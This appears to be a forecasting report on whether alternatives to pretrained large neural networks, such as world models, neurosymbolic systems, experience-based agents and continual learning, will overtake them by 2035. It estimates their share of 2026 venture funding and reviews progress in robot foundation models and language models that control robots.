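In two laboratories that were not in its training data, V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that learned by imitation, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan a movement, while a video generator took four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, calls this a 15-fold advantage, but V-JEPA 2 evaluated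 ten times as many candidate movements, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. The robot still needed a separate picture for each stage of the task, and the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked.

The newest version does better, mostly in simulation. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains the world model together with a network that proposes sensible movements, so planning no longer starts from random ones. LeWAM reached the goal in 93.5% of attempts across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On the four tasks that were also tested with goals 100 steps away, it succeeded only 46.2% of the time at that distance. JEPA will have succeeded if robots that learned mainly from video can do long household jobs in unfamiliar homes, and do them better than robots built on pretrained language models.

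Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, builds a different kind of world model. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) divides the field into renderers, which produce images for people to look at; simulators, which produce geometry and physics that software can compute with; and planners, which choose actions. V-JEPA 2's controller is a planner, while World Labs concentrates on simulators. Its product Marble turns text, pictures or video into a three-dimensional scene, along with solid surfaces that a physics program can use to calculate collisions. Its newer model, Atlas, can often reconstruct a real place faithfully from only two or three photographs.

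Li rejects text as the main source of knowledge, but not pretraining or scale. World Labs admits that generated objects can look right but have the wrong size or surfaces that pass through each other. It also admits that three-dimensional data is far scarcer than video. The approach would clearly succeed if a robot trained only in generated scenes worked equally well in real buildings.

### Neurosymbolic systems

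Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements, such as "a daughter is a child", and uses rules to draw conclusions from them. Neurosymbolic systems combine this approach with neural networks. Their supporters argue that a network should not have to learn all its reasoning from examples.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves mathematical Olympiad geometry problems, shows how the two parts can work together. A symbolic program deduces everything it can from the problem. If that isn't enough to find a proof, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. The model's suggestions can be wrong without making the proof wrong, because the program checks every step. In 2024 the system solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems.

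Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes other ways to combine neural networks with symbolic AI. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a neural network to pick out promising moves, so it had to search only a tiny part of the tree of possible games. A language model can also translate a question into Python code, run the code and report the answer.

Explicit rules can greatly reduce the training data an AI system needs. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, built a hybrid of a neural network and explicit rules that answers questions about how objects in a picture are arranged. Mao says a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth. Rules can also be cheap to run. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case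 and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, for $0.000035 a puzzle. Combining the program with a neural solver raised the score to 31.53% on a competition's hidden puzzles. Both scores are low, and GPT-6 Astra does much better on the test's successor, ARC-AGI-3, though it costs far more to run.

The best-known objection is the "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued in 2019 that since the 1950s, general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. His argument gained support in 2025, when general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary prose, with no symbolic program. LeCun also rejects neurosymbolic methods, calling them "incompatible"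 with the way neural networks learn.

Stockfish, the best chess program, still combines a neural network with explicit search. Such hybrids seem to do best where the rules are complete, as in chess and geometry. Everyday knowledge is much harder to write down. The Cyc project has collected more than 25 million common-sense rules since 1984, but rules such as "people love their children" have many exceptions. A convincing success would be a hybrid that beats equally expensive language models on varied paid work, like the projects in the Remote Labor Index. It would also have to lose its lead when the symbolic part is switched off.

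### Agents that learn from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, wants AI to stop depending on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton argue that systems that learn from human writing will struggle to get far beyond what people already know. They propose agents that act for months or years and learn from measured results, such as a student's exam score or the strength of a new material.

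The best demonstration is still AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with the rules of a game and a network that played at random. For each move, it used the network's suggestions to search ahead and usually found a better move. It then trained the network to suggest that move and to predict the winner, which made the next search stronger. Within 24 hours it was playing chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level.

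Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind these game-playing systems (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). These methods are harder to apply to real jobs than to chess, where a computer can simulate a whole game very quickly and always knows who won. AlphaZero played about 44 million games to learn chess. If each attempt at a real job took a day, 1,000 agents working in parallel would need about 120 years to make that many attempts. Silver's agents therefore need to learn from far fewer attempts, or to practise in simulations good enough to replace the real world.

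Silver's idea would succeed if an agent with no pretraining on human text became the best system at open-ended work such as engineering. Systems that start from a language model and then practise are much weaker evidence for it, because their starting knowledge comes from people.

### Brain-inspired and continually learning systems

Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it. The model can keep notes and reread them, but it doesn't build up skill over months as a new employee does. Continual learning researchers want models to keep training while people use them.

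Simply continuing to train a network doesn't work well, because new lessons can overwrite old ones (catastrophic forgetting) and the network gradually loses the ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured the second problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) by training networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new, randomly set ones. Networks with this change kept learning new tasks, but this doesn't show that they remembered earlier ones.

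Sutton still considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to pursue this. His new company, Oak Lab, assumes that the world is too complex for any agent or simulator to capture in advance, so an agent has to keep correcting itself. It aims to build a network with a trillion weights that learns all the time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

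That is very ambitious. On current hardware, a trillion-weight network running on 20 watts could make only about three full updates a second. Oak Lab would need much more efficient chips or a network that uses only a small part of itself at a time.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects a more complete break. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he argues that most of the brain starts out knowing almost nothing and learns a model of the world from experience. A smaller, largely inborn part supplies drives such as hunger and the wish for company, which act somewhat like rewards in reinforcement learning. The brain then favours plans it expects to satisfy those drives.

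Nobody has built a general system like this. The main evidence that it could work is that people become competent adults with very little data and, by the rough estimate given earlier, about 100,000 times less computation than language models need. However, evolution may have done much of the learning in advance. A fair test would be whether a system can learn a profession from a few years of experience, without first training on a large share of everything people have written.

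In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that once researchers find the right algorithm, turning an unimpressive prototype into superintelligence might take fairly little extra work. If so, weak results today are little evidence of whether the approach will win, which also makes Byrnes's forecast hard to check before it comes true.

### Leading developers absorb rival ideas

Most of these researchers still use large neural networks and a lot of computing power. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video. Its average accuracy on six recognition tests rose four points as the team increased the data, model size, training time and video quality. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) says the model improves with more training compute. Ineffable Intelligence will train its agents on Nvidia's newest chips through Google Cloud, according to Adshead's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud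 deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026).

Leading developers also borrow ideas from their critics. Reinforcement learning was Sutton's field for decades before OpenAI used it to train its first reasoning model, and language models now routinely write and run code, as neurosymbolic researchers had recommended. More borrowing is likely. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, includes "technological paradigm shifts" among four routes to superintelligence. Big companies can also buy rivals. In September, World Labs (2026) announced that it would join the chipmaker AMD. An alternative idea could therefore succeed even if every company founded to pursue it disappears.

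### A rule for telling approaches apart

The earlier claim about dominance rests on three parts of the current approach: a large neural network, pretraining on broad data, and reinforcement learning. A workable rule is that a system belongs to another approach if something else does the main job of any of these parts, but not if the system only adds something new to them.

In doubtful cases, researchers can remove the standard part and test what is left. If the system keeps at least half of its score, it relies mainly on something else. In its developers' tests, AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems with its language model and 14 without it. It kept 56% of its score, so it counts as another approach.

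V-JEPA 2 is harder to classify. It is a large neural network that depends on pretraining with internet video, as the current approach does. But it counts as another approach because its robot controller chooses every movement by planning and uses no reinforcement learning. If AMI Labs trained a similar model to act by reinforcement learning, that model would belong to the current approach even though it predicted embeddings, because the rule treats the choice of what to predict as a change within pretraining. LeCun would probably disagree, since that choice is central to JEPA.

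Suppose instead that in 2031 a developer sells a language model that keeps updating its weights as it works. The model clearly belongs to the current approach at release, but a year later much of its skill might come from experience. To find out how much, the developer could give a copy without pretraining the same year of experience. If the original scored 80 on a test and the copy scored 30, pretraining would still account for most of the original's score. If the copy scored 50, experience would account for most of it, and the model would count as another approach. Developers may never run this expensive experiment, so a forecasting question should name a panel to judge from whatever evidence they publish.

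### How the rule changes the forecast

The table gives rough probabilities for the earlier claim that at least four of the top five systems at the end of 2035 will belong to the current approach.

| What counts as another approach | Language model that keeps learning in use | Chance the current approach still dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Any major new part | Another approach | 25% |
| Something that takes over a central part's job | Current approach, if pretraining still matters most | 70% |
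| Only systems without a large neural network | Current approach | 97% |

Under the loosest rule, another addition as big as reinforcement learning for reasoning would count as a new approach, and one is likely by 2035. Under the strictest rule, even the complete success of LeCun's or Silver's approach would count as a success for the current one. Two forecasters who expect the same technical future could therefore give answers 72 percentage points apart.

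The starting estimate for the middle row comes from the historical rate of replacement. Deep neural networks replaced hand-designed methods in image recognition in 2012. In the 14 years since, only one change at the frontier counts as a replacement under the rule: around 2018 to 2020, pretraining on broad data replaced training a separate network for each task. A new approach would probably have to emerge by 2033 to supply two of the top five systems in 2035. At a constant rate of one replacement every 14 years, the chance of none in the seven years to 2033 is e^(−7/14), or 61%.

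A single replacement is very little data. The estimate should be somewhat higher because no candidate has yet produced a general system close to the leading models, and because developers can often add a good idea without replacing anything. It shouldn't be much higher, because AI that automates research could also discover a replacement sooner. Before accounting for funding, 70% is a reasonable estimate.

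## Measuring the money behind other approaches, and what it shows

The estimated 70% chance that the current approach will be dominant in 2035 doesn't account for how much money rival approaches have. Investors put several billion dollars into those rivals in 2026, around 1% of what they put into AI companies. The exact share depends on a few judgement calls, and a low share is weak evidence that the rivals will fail.

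### Choosing a total to divide by

Venture capital, which investors put into private companies in return for shares, is the easiest total to use because databases list each deal. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* reports that AI firms received $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital. *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (Çelebi, 2026) reports a lower figure from the data company Crunchbase, probably because the two sources classify different firms as AI firms.

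The categories in the OECD total can mislead. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI follow the current approach, but they are counted under "IT infrastructure and hosting", which received $109.3 billion, instead of "Generative AI", which received $35.3 billion. The total also includes about $20 billion for health and drug companies, most of which apply AI instead of looking for new kinds of it.

Capital spending is a much larger total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes this as nearly three times the level of two years earlier. But a data centre can train almost any neural network, so this money can't be assigned to one approach. Adding it to venture capital would also count some dollars twice, because AI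 developers use investors' money to rent those data centres. Research budgets would be the best measure, since they pay for people to try ideas, but companies rarely publish them broken down by method.

Venture capital is therefore the practical choice, as long as the rounds and the total come from the same period. The best-known rounds for other approaches closed in 2026, when the total was much larger than in 2025. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) puts worldwide venture capital at $698.3 billion in the first three quarters, twice the figure a year earlier. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that American deals made up $515.8 billion and that AI took 82.7% of that, or $427 billion. Assuming AI took 40% of the money elsewhere, the world total for AI was about $500 billion. As a check, International Business Times'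 *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports a share that would give about $460 billion.

### Counting the rounds

Two companies are clearly pursuing other approaches. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which builds world models, raised $1.03 billion in March, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) calls this Europe's largest seed round (a company's first substantial funding). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin describe a system that uses no pretraining and does not imitate people.

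Other cases are less clear. World Labs (2026) announced $1 billion in funding in February, but its models depend on pretraining and scale. Odyssey, another world-model company, raised $310 million at a $1.45 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026). Flapping Airplanes, a startup worth $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026), wants to train AI with less data and compute, partly by rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips. If it succeeds, the result may be an efficiency gain within the current approach.

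The high bound includes the funding Emulate was reportedly seeking, which may never arrive. Emulate and its investors had not agreed terms in September, according to Dina (2026) in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*. The low bound includes only completed rounds for companies that clearly qualify.

| Company | Aim | Amount, January to September 2026 | Bound |
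|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience alone | $1.1 billion | Low and high |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion | Low and high |
| World Labs | Three-dimensional world models | $1 billion | High |
| Emulate | World models | Up to $700 million, in talks | High |
| Flourish | Brain-inspired AI | About $500 million, in talks | High |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million | High |
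| Mirendil | AI research, method unclear | $200 million | High |
| Flapping Airplanes | Less data and compute | $180 million | High |

The low bound adds up to $2.1 billion and the high bound to $5.0 billion, or 0.4% and 1.0% of $500 billion. These figures leave out small rounds, which rarely make the news. In 2025, deals above $100 million made up 73% of AI venture capital by value, according to the OECD. If such deals make up the same share of funding for other approaches, dividing by 0.73 to account for the missing rounds gives 0.6% to 1.4%.

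A single company can change the estimate. Project Prometheus raised $12 billion in June, according to Webull's *OpenAI, xAI, Project Prometheus Fuel $463 Billion Venture Funding Surge*. Its approach is unclear, but counting it among the other approaches would raise the high bound to 3.8%. CB Insights' *Venture Report Q1 2026* (2026) attributes 43% of all venture funding in the first quarter to OpenAI's $122 billion round. Removing that round from the total gives a range of 0.8% to 1.8%.

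Comparing seed rounds with OpenAI's fundraising is also a little unfair, because mature companies need money for customers and data centres as well as research. Early-stage deals have made up about a quarter of AI venture capital over the past decade. If that still holds, other approaches received roughly 2% to 6% of early-stage money. That share is a better guide to how investors divide their money among new companies.

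### Common errors in the count

The easiest mistake is to compare funding rounds with a total from a different year. The rounds for AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and World Labs add up to $3.1 billion, which is 1.2% of the OECD's figure for 2025 but 0.6% of the 2026 total. Dates within the year matter too. Flapping Airplanes raised another $1 billion in October, too late to be included in a total that stops in September.

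For 2025, the low bound is close to zero, because neither AMI Labs nor Ineffable Intelligence had yet raised its large round. A generous high bound could include Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, which raised about $2 billion each that year, plus European "novel AI". IO+'s *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports $3.4 billion for that category, but half went to Mistral, which builds language models much like OpenAI's. Without Mistral, the high bound is $7.7 billion, or 3.0% of the 2025 total. That is almost certainly too high, since Thinking Machines and Reflection AI also work on large pretrained models.

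Other labels have the same problem. The Associated Press reports that Fei-Fei Li told readers "world model" covers a video generator, a language model that improvises a game and an ordinary physics engine. "Neolab" means only that a startup does research before it sells products. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) describes a neolab that runs automated loops to improve AI, work that could easily strengthen the current approach.

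Acquisitions don't belong in the numerator either. AMD is paying $8.2 billion in shares for World Labs, according to *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). That payment goes to World Labs' owners, and only some of it, if any, will fund more research.

### Public money and hidden research

Public programmes are small by comparison. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, set aside £42 million to find ways of making AI hardware far cheaper. In 2018 DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced a campaign of more than $2 billion, spread over several years and many kinds of AI. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) typically gives each of its AI institutes about $20 million over five years, or about $4 million a year. Even if public funders spent $1 billion a year on other approaches, which is probably generous, nine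 months of that spending would add only 0.15 percentage points to the share.

Research inside large companies could matter much more. Emulate's founders came from Google DeepMind's world-model team, and Meta paid for V-JEPA 2 before LeCun left. Venture capital data doesn't include what either company spent on that work. Google plans to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026. If it spent a hypothetical 1% of that on research into other approaches, the $2 billion would nearly equal the rounds for AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence combined. The AMD deal will also make World Labs' spending harder to see, because it will become part of a chipmaker's research budget.

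Venture capital leaves out much of the money invested in AI. By an experimental OECD estimate, AI-related investment of all kinds in the European Union could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times worldwide AI venture capital that year. The share of AI research spending that goes to other approaches could easily be several times their share of venture capital.

### Whether research has narrowed

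Published papers offer another way to measure how widely researchers spread their efforts. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger et al., 2020) identified about 100,000 AI papers among 1.8 million research papers and used their abstracts to measure the variety of topics. Variety grew from the late 2000s, then levelled off and began to fall in the mid-2010s, even as the number of papers rose quickly. A few topics related to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, accounted for a growing share.

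Companies had narrower research interests than universities, even after the researchers adjusted for how many papers each published. Companies were also influential. In 2020, 20% of AI papers had at least one company author, and other researchers cited such papers more often. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, had narrower interests than their size would suggest.

The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT. Repeating the study today would miss more than the original did, because leading developers now publish less of their best work. The funding figures suggest that the field is still concentrated, but that investors were more willing to back alternatives in 2026 than in 2025.

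OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* acknowledges that concentrating on one method may save effort that would otherwise go into dead ends. But it also describes how a method can get ahead for reasons unrelated to its merits. For example, chipmakers developed graphics processors for video games, and these happened to make deep learning cheap. Once a method leads, companies build tools and train staff for it, which makes the next project cheaper. Researchers who need quick results then have little reason to work on anything else.

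### What low funding implies about the odds

Investors may be avoiding other approaches because they have looked closely at them and think they are weak, or because the current approach offers safer returns. The share would be low in either case, so we can't tell from the share alone which explanation is right.

Funding share is also a poor way to tell future winners from losers, because nearly all new methods start with little money. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of approaches that eventually take over have less than 2% of funding nine years earlier, and that 98% of those that fail do too. If the chance of replacement was 30% beforehand, learning that the share is below 2% lowers it only to 28%. A forecaster would need a much larger gap between the 90% and the 98% to draw a strong conclusion.

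Company valuations are somewhat more informative, because investors pay more for a company when they think a huge success is likelier. Ineffable Intelligence was worth $5.1 billion after its seed round. For illustration, assume that replacing the current approach would make it worth $1.4 trillion in 2035, roughly the valuation OpenAI sought in September. Assume also that investors want a return of 25% a year for nine years, and that later funding rounds halve their stake. The calculation is then:

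$5.1 billion × 1.25⁹ ÷ ($1.4 trillion × 0.5) ≈ 5%

On these assumptions, the price is consistent with at most about a 5% chance that the company replaces the current approach, since part of its value comes from possible smaller successes. AMI Labs' valuation of about $4.5 billion gives a similar figure. Together, the two companies account for up to about 10 percentage points. If the total chance is 30%, the rest would have to come from the large developers or from startups that are less prominent or don't exist yet, which seems plausible.

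The money behind the current approach may even help a rival one. Most other approaches still use neural networks, so a developer could move its chips and many of its researchers to a better method within months. Some approaches could reuse less. For example, a network that learns continuously on 20 watts might need new hardware, and software tuned for today's models could be useless for it. But the prospects of most candidates depend on how much computing power they could get after a convincing result, which would be far more than 1% of the total.

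### Whether a missing idea means a long delay

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that human-level AI could come soon even if it needs another breakthrough. He disagrees with the many people who conclude that it must be far away because they doubt language models will reach it.

The argument uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, gives 16 years. If something has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is:

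t / (a + t)

The chance reaches 25% when t = a/3. That gives three years for an advance as big as the transformer and about five for one as big as deep learning. Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter, because the number of researchers is growing and AI is starting to help them.

Alexander also thinks developers could exploit a new idea quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large clusters now exist. If language models stopped improving, labs would try the alternatives they already had, and progress would resume after a few months. Recent history offers some support for this view, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for almost three years, yet capability scores rose faster after reasoning models arrived in 2024.

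However, OpenAI could add reasoning to its existing language models, while a real replacement for them might not be ready when it is needed. History also supports the view that missing ideas could take decades. On Alexander's own list of landmarks, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, from modern deep learning. For much of that time, researchers had the basic idea but lacked the hardware and data.

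Lindy's Law itself allows for long delays. For a nine-year-old method, it gives a 31% chance of waiting more than 20 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. A missing idea doesn't justify confidence in an early date or, as Alexander rightly says, in a late one.

The number of missing ideas matters more than either side usually acknowledges. If major ideas arrive at random, on average once every 14 years, the chance of at least one in the next seven years is 39%, and the chance of at least two is 9%. By 2040, those chances rise to 63% and 26%. Someone who thinks AI lacks only continual learning should therefore expect a much shorter delay than someone who thinks it also lacks reliable reasoning and an understanding of the physical world.

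### How often AI methods change

The rate of one change every 14 years comes from the earlier count of replacements since 2012, and other ways of counting give very different answers. If n changes happen in T years and the rate stays constant, the chance of no change in the next seven years is e^(−7n/T). The seven years run to the end of 2033, the deadline used earlier for a new approach to emerge.

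| Which changes count | Changes | Period | Chance of none by the end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's landmarks after deep learning: transformers, chatbots, reasoning | 3 | 16 years | 27% |
| Replacements of a central part since 2012: pretraining | 1 | 14 years | 61% |
| New dominant methods since 1956: statistical learning, deep learning, pretraining | 3 | 70 years | 74% |
| Deep learning alone since 1956 | 1 | 70 years | 90% |

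The first row counts two additions, chatbots and reasoning, that did not replace the central parts. It fits the loosest definition of another approach, for which the earlier estimate of dominance was 25%. Using the rows that start in 1956, when AI got its name, means assuming that the field changes no faster now than when it had a few hundred researchers. The second row fits the definition best but is based on a single event. A standard 90% confidence interval for its rate puts the chance of no change between 9% and 97%.

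Applying Lindy's Law to pretraining, which took over about seven years ago, gives 50%. The most relevant methods therefore give estimates between 50% and 75%, and choosing within that range takes judgement. The upper half seems more likely because no strong rival has emerged so far and large developers tend to absorb new ideas.

### A working estimate

Companies pursuing other approaches received an estimated 1% or so of AI venture capital in the first three quarters of 2026 (range 0.6% to 1.4%), or up to 4% if Project Prometheus is included. That small share slightly raises the chance that the current approach will still dominate at the end of 2035, while the jump in these companies' funding since 2025 and the ease of moving chips to a new method lower it. These effects roughly cancel, so the estimate stays at 70%, though other reasonable assumptions would give anything from 50% to 85%.

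If AI needs one major new idea, the 14-year rate gives a median wait of about ten years, with a 25% chance that the idea arrives within four years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 32. Scaling it up might take another three years, somewhat less than the five between the transformer and ChatGPT. For a forecaster who is sure that such an idea is needed, the median date for its full effect is therefore around 2039.

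## Forecasting what robots will be able to do

Developers increasingly build robot software the way they build language models. The resulting robot foundation models turn camera images and instructions into movements. Forecasting robots' abilities means estimating whether these models will keep improving with more data and when they will be reliable enough to work without someone watching.

### From a camera image to a movement

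Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, set the basic design. Google took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it to reply in numbers that a robot can follow, as Lee explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026). Control runs in a loop:

1. The robot sends the model a camera image and an instruction, such as "move coke can to Taylor Swift".
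2. The model replies with a short row of numbers. Three give the gripper's next position, three give its angle, and one sets how far it opens.
3. The robot moves a few inches, takes a new picture and asks again. A simple task can take dozens of rounds.

The robot took the can to the photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data. The model had learned to recognize her face from internet data and combined that with movements it had learned from robots, so a robot model can gain a lot from ordinary pretraining.

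RT-2 was too large to run on the robot, and a walking robot can't keep its balance if it has to wait for commands from a data centre. Humanoid makers therefore split the work between a slow model and a fast one. In Figure's *Helix*, the slow model interprets the scene and the instruction, and the fast one turns the result into movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version whose fast model controls the whole body, from the legs to individual fingers, using cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and the positions of the robot's joints.

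### Where the training data come from

Teleoperation gives the most precise data because it records every joint angle along with the video, but it is slow. For RT-2, people steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 short tasks over 17 months, or about 20 per robot per day.

Recordings of people are much cheaper. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from first-person human video alone. Other companies record people's hand movements with wearable devices. But a robot's hands and joints differ from a person's, so the model still has to learn how to reproduce the recorded movements.

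Simulation costs even less per hour and works well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one control program on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and the program then ran on real robots without further training. The lowest layer of Helix 02 trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on friction and tiny deformations that are difficult to measure.

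Robots can also learn from their own practice by reinforcement learning, which can make them faster than the people who taught them.

### Whether more data helps as it did for text

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) pooled 327 papers and found that robot models improve with data, model size and compute along a power law, meaning that each doubling of an input cuts the error by the same percentage. Performance improved faster on robot tasks than on language tasks, though from a low starting point. A survey like this probably overstates the benefits of scaling, because researchers seldom publish results in which a larger model did no better.

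The kind of data matters as much as the amount. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tested robots that learn by copying demonstrations. In new surroundings, the gap between the robots' score and a perfect score shrank as a power law in the number of rooms and objects they had trained on. Adding demonstrations with the same rooms and objects produced no clear power law. The number of rooms and objects in a company's training data is therefore more useful to know than the hours of data.

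The startup Generalist ran a much larger test in November 2025. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes models pretrained on 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Their error followed this formula:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the number of recorded action sequences, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each task. For illustration, if α were 0.2, ten times the data would cut the error by 37%. Error fell on all 16 sets of tasks, and real robots succeeded more often in blind comparisons. Models with 1 billion weights stopped improving with more data, while those with 7 billion kept improving.

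DeepMind's scaling law for text includes a term, E, for the error that remains with unlimited data. Generalist's formula has no such term, and Lin and colleagues left it out because six data points were too few to estimate it. The omission hardly matters while a robot's success rate rises from 50% to 80%, but it matters a great deal near 99%. If 3% of attempts fail because the gripper is too weak, more data can't raise the success rate above 97%, and a curve fitted to the early results won't show that limit.

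### The newest results from robot companies

In April 2026, Generalist released GEN-1, a model pretrained on half a million hours of recordings from wearable devices and no robot data. After about one hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 averaged 99% success, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining on the same tasks. It folded a box in 12 seconds, while earlier models took 34. Generalist ran these tests itself on tasks it describes as simple, and says GEN-1 did not reach 99% on other tasks it tried.

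Figure ran a harder test in September to see whether a humanoid can do chores in homes it has never entered. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the results for Figure's Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes near San Francisco.

| Chore | Complete successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | 94 of 140 | 67% |
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 | 62% |
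| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 | 40% |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 56% |

Figure counted a trial as a failure if the robot left even one toy on the floor, ran out of time or needed a person to step in for safety. The evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), and no test task made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data. An otherwise identical model without pretraining on human recordings succeeded only 9% of the time. Figure's term for the test, "zero-shot", applies only to the homes and objects. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the model had already trained on these three chores in other places.

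Figure also claims a scaling law. It trained models on one, two, four and eight units of human data, and the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. But these results measure errors in predicting movements. Figure reports success rates only for full pretraining and no pretraining, so they don't show how much more often the robot would succeed at making a bed with twice the data.

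Physical Intelligence, another startup, has concentrated on transferring skills between robots. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's π0.7 model folded clothes on two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. If such transfer works widely, data from each robot can help every other robot. In October the company let outside developers adapt its models to their own machines, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). This should eventually produce independent results.

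### Language models that control robots

General language models were the biggest surprise of late 2026. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026), Williams describes how GPT-6 Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, improving over five attempts. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It was also too slow to directly control a four-legged robot, which ran for only five seconds.

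*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared Astra with conventional control software on a two-armed robot. On the harder object-selection test, Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts and the conventional software in 30%. Astra cost about $5 per attempt.

Newer models have improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one rating, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of outscoring a rival. For two years, the best model's odds of outscoring π0, the leader in October 2024, doubled about every five months. Since September, they have doubled about every five weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now rank first and second, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

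Playground suspects that developers have begun training these models for robot use, because better coding and general ability don't explain the jump. Google's newest general model, Gemini 4 Carbon, rates only 70 points (1.5 times the odds) above Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6.2 Astra rates 317 points (about six times the odds) above GPT-6 Astra.

These ratings are relative, and the absolute results are much less impressive. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, counting the failed attempts. Even if every attempt succeeded, the computing for three minutes of robot work would cost about $12, or $240 an hour.

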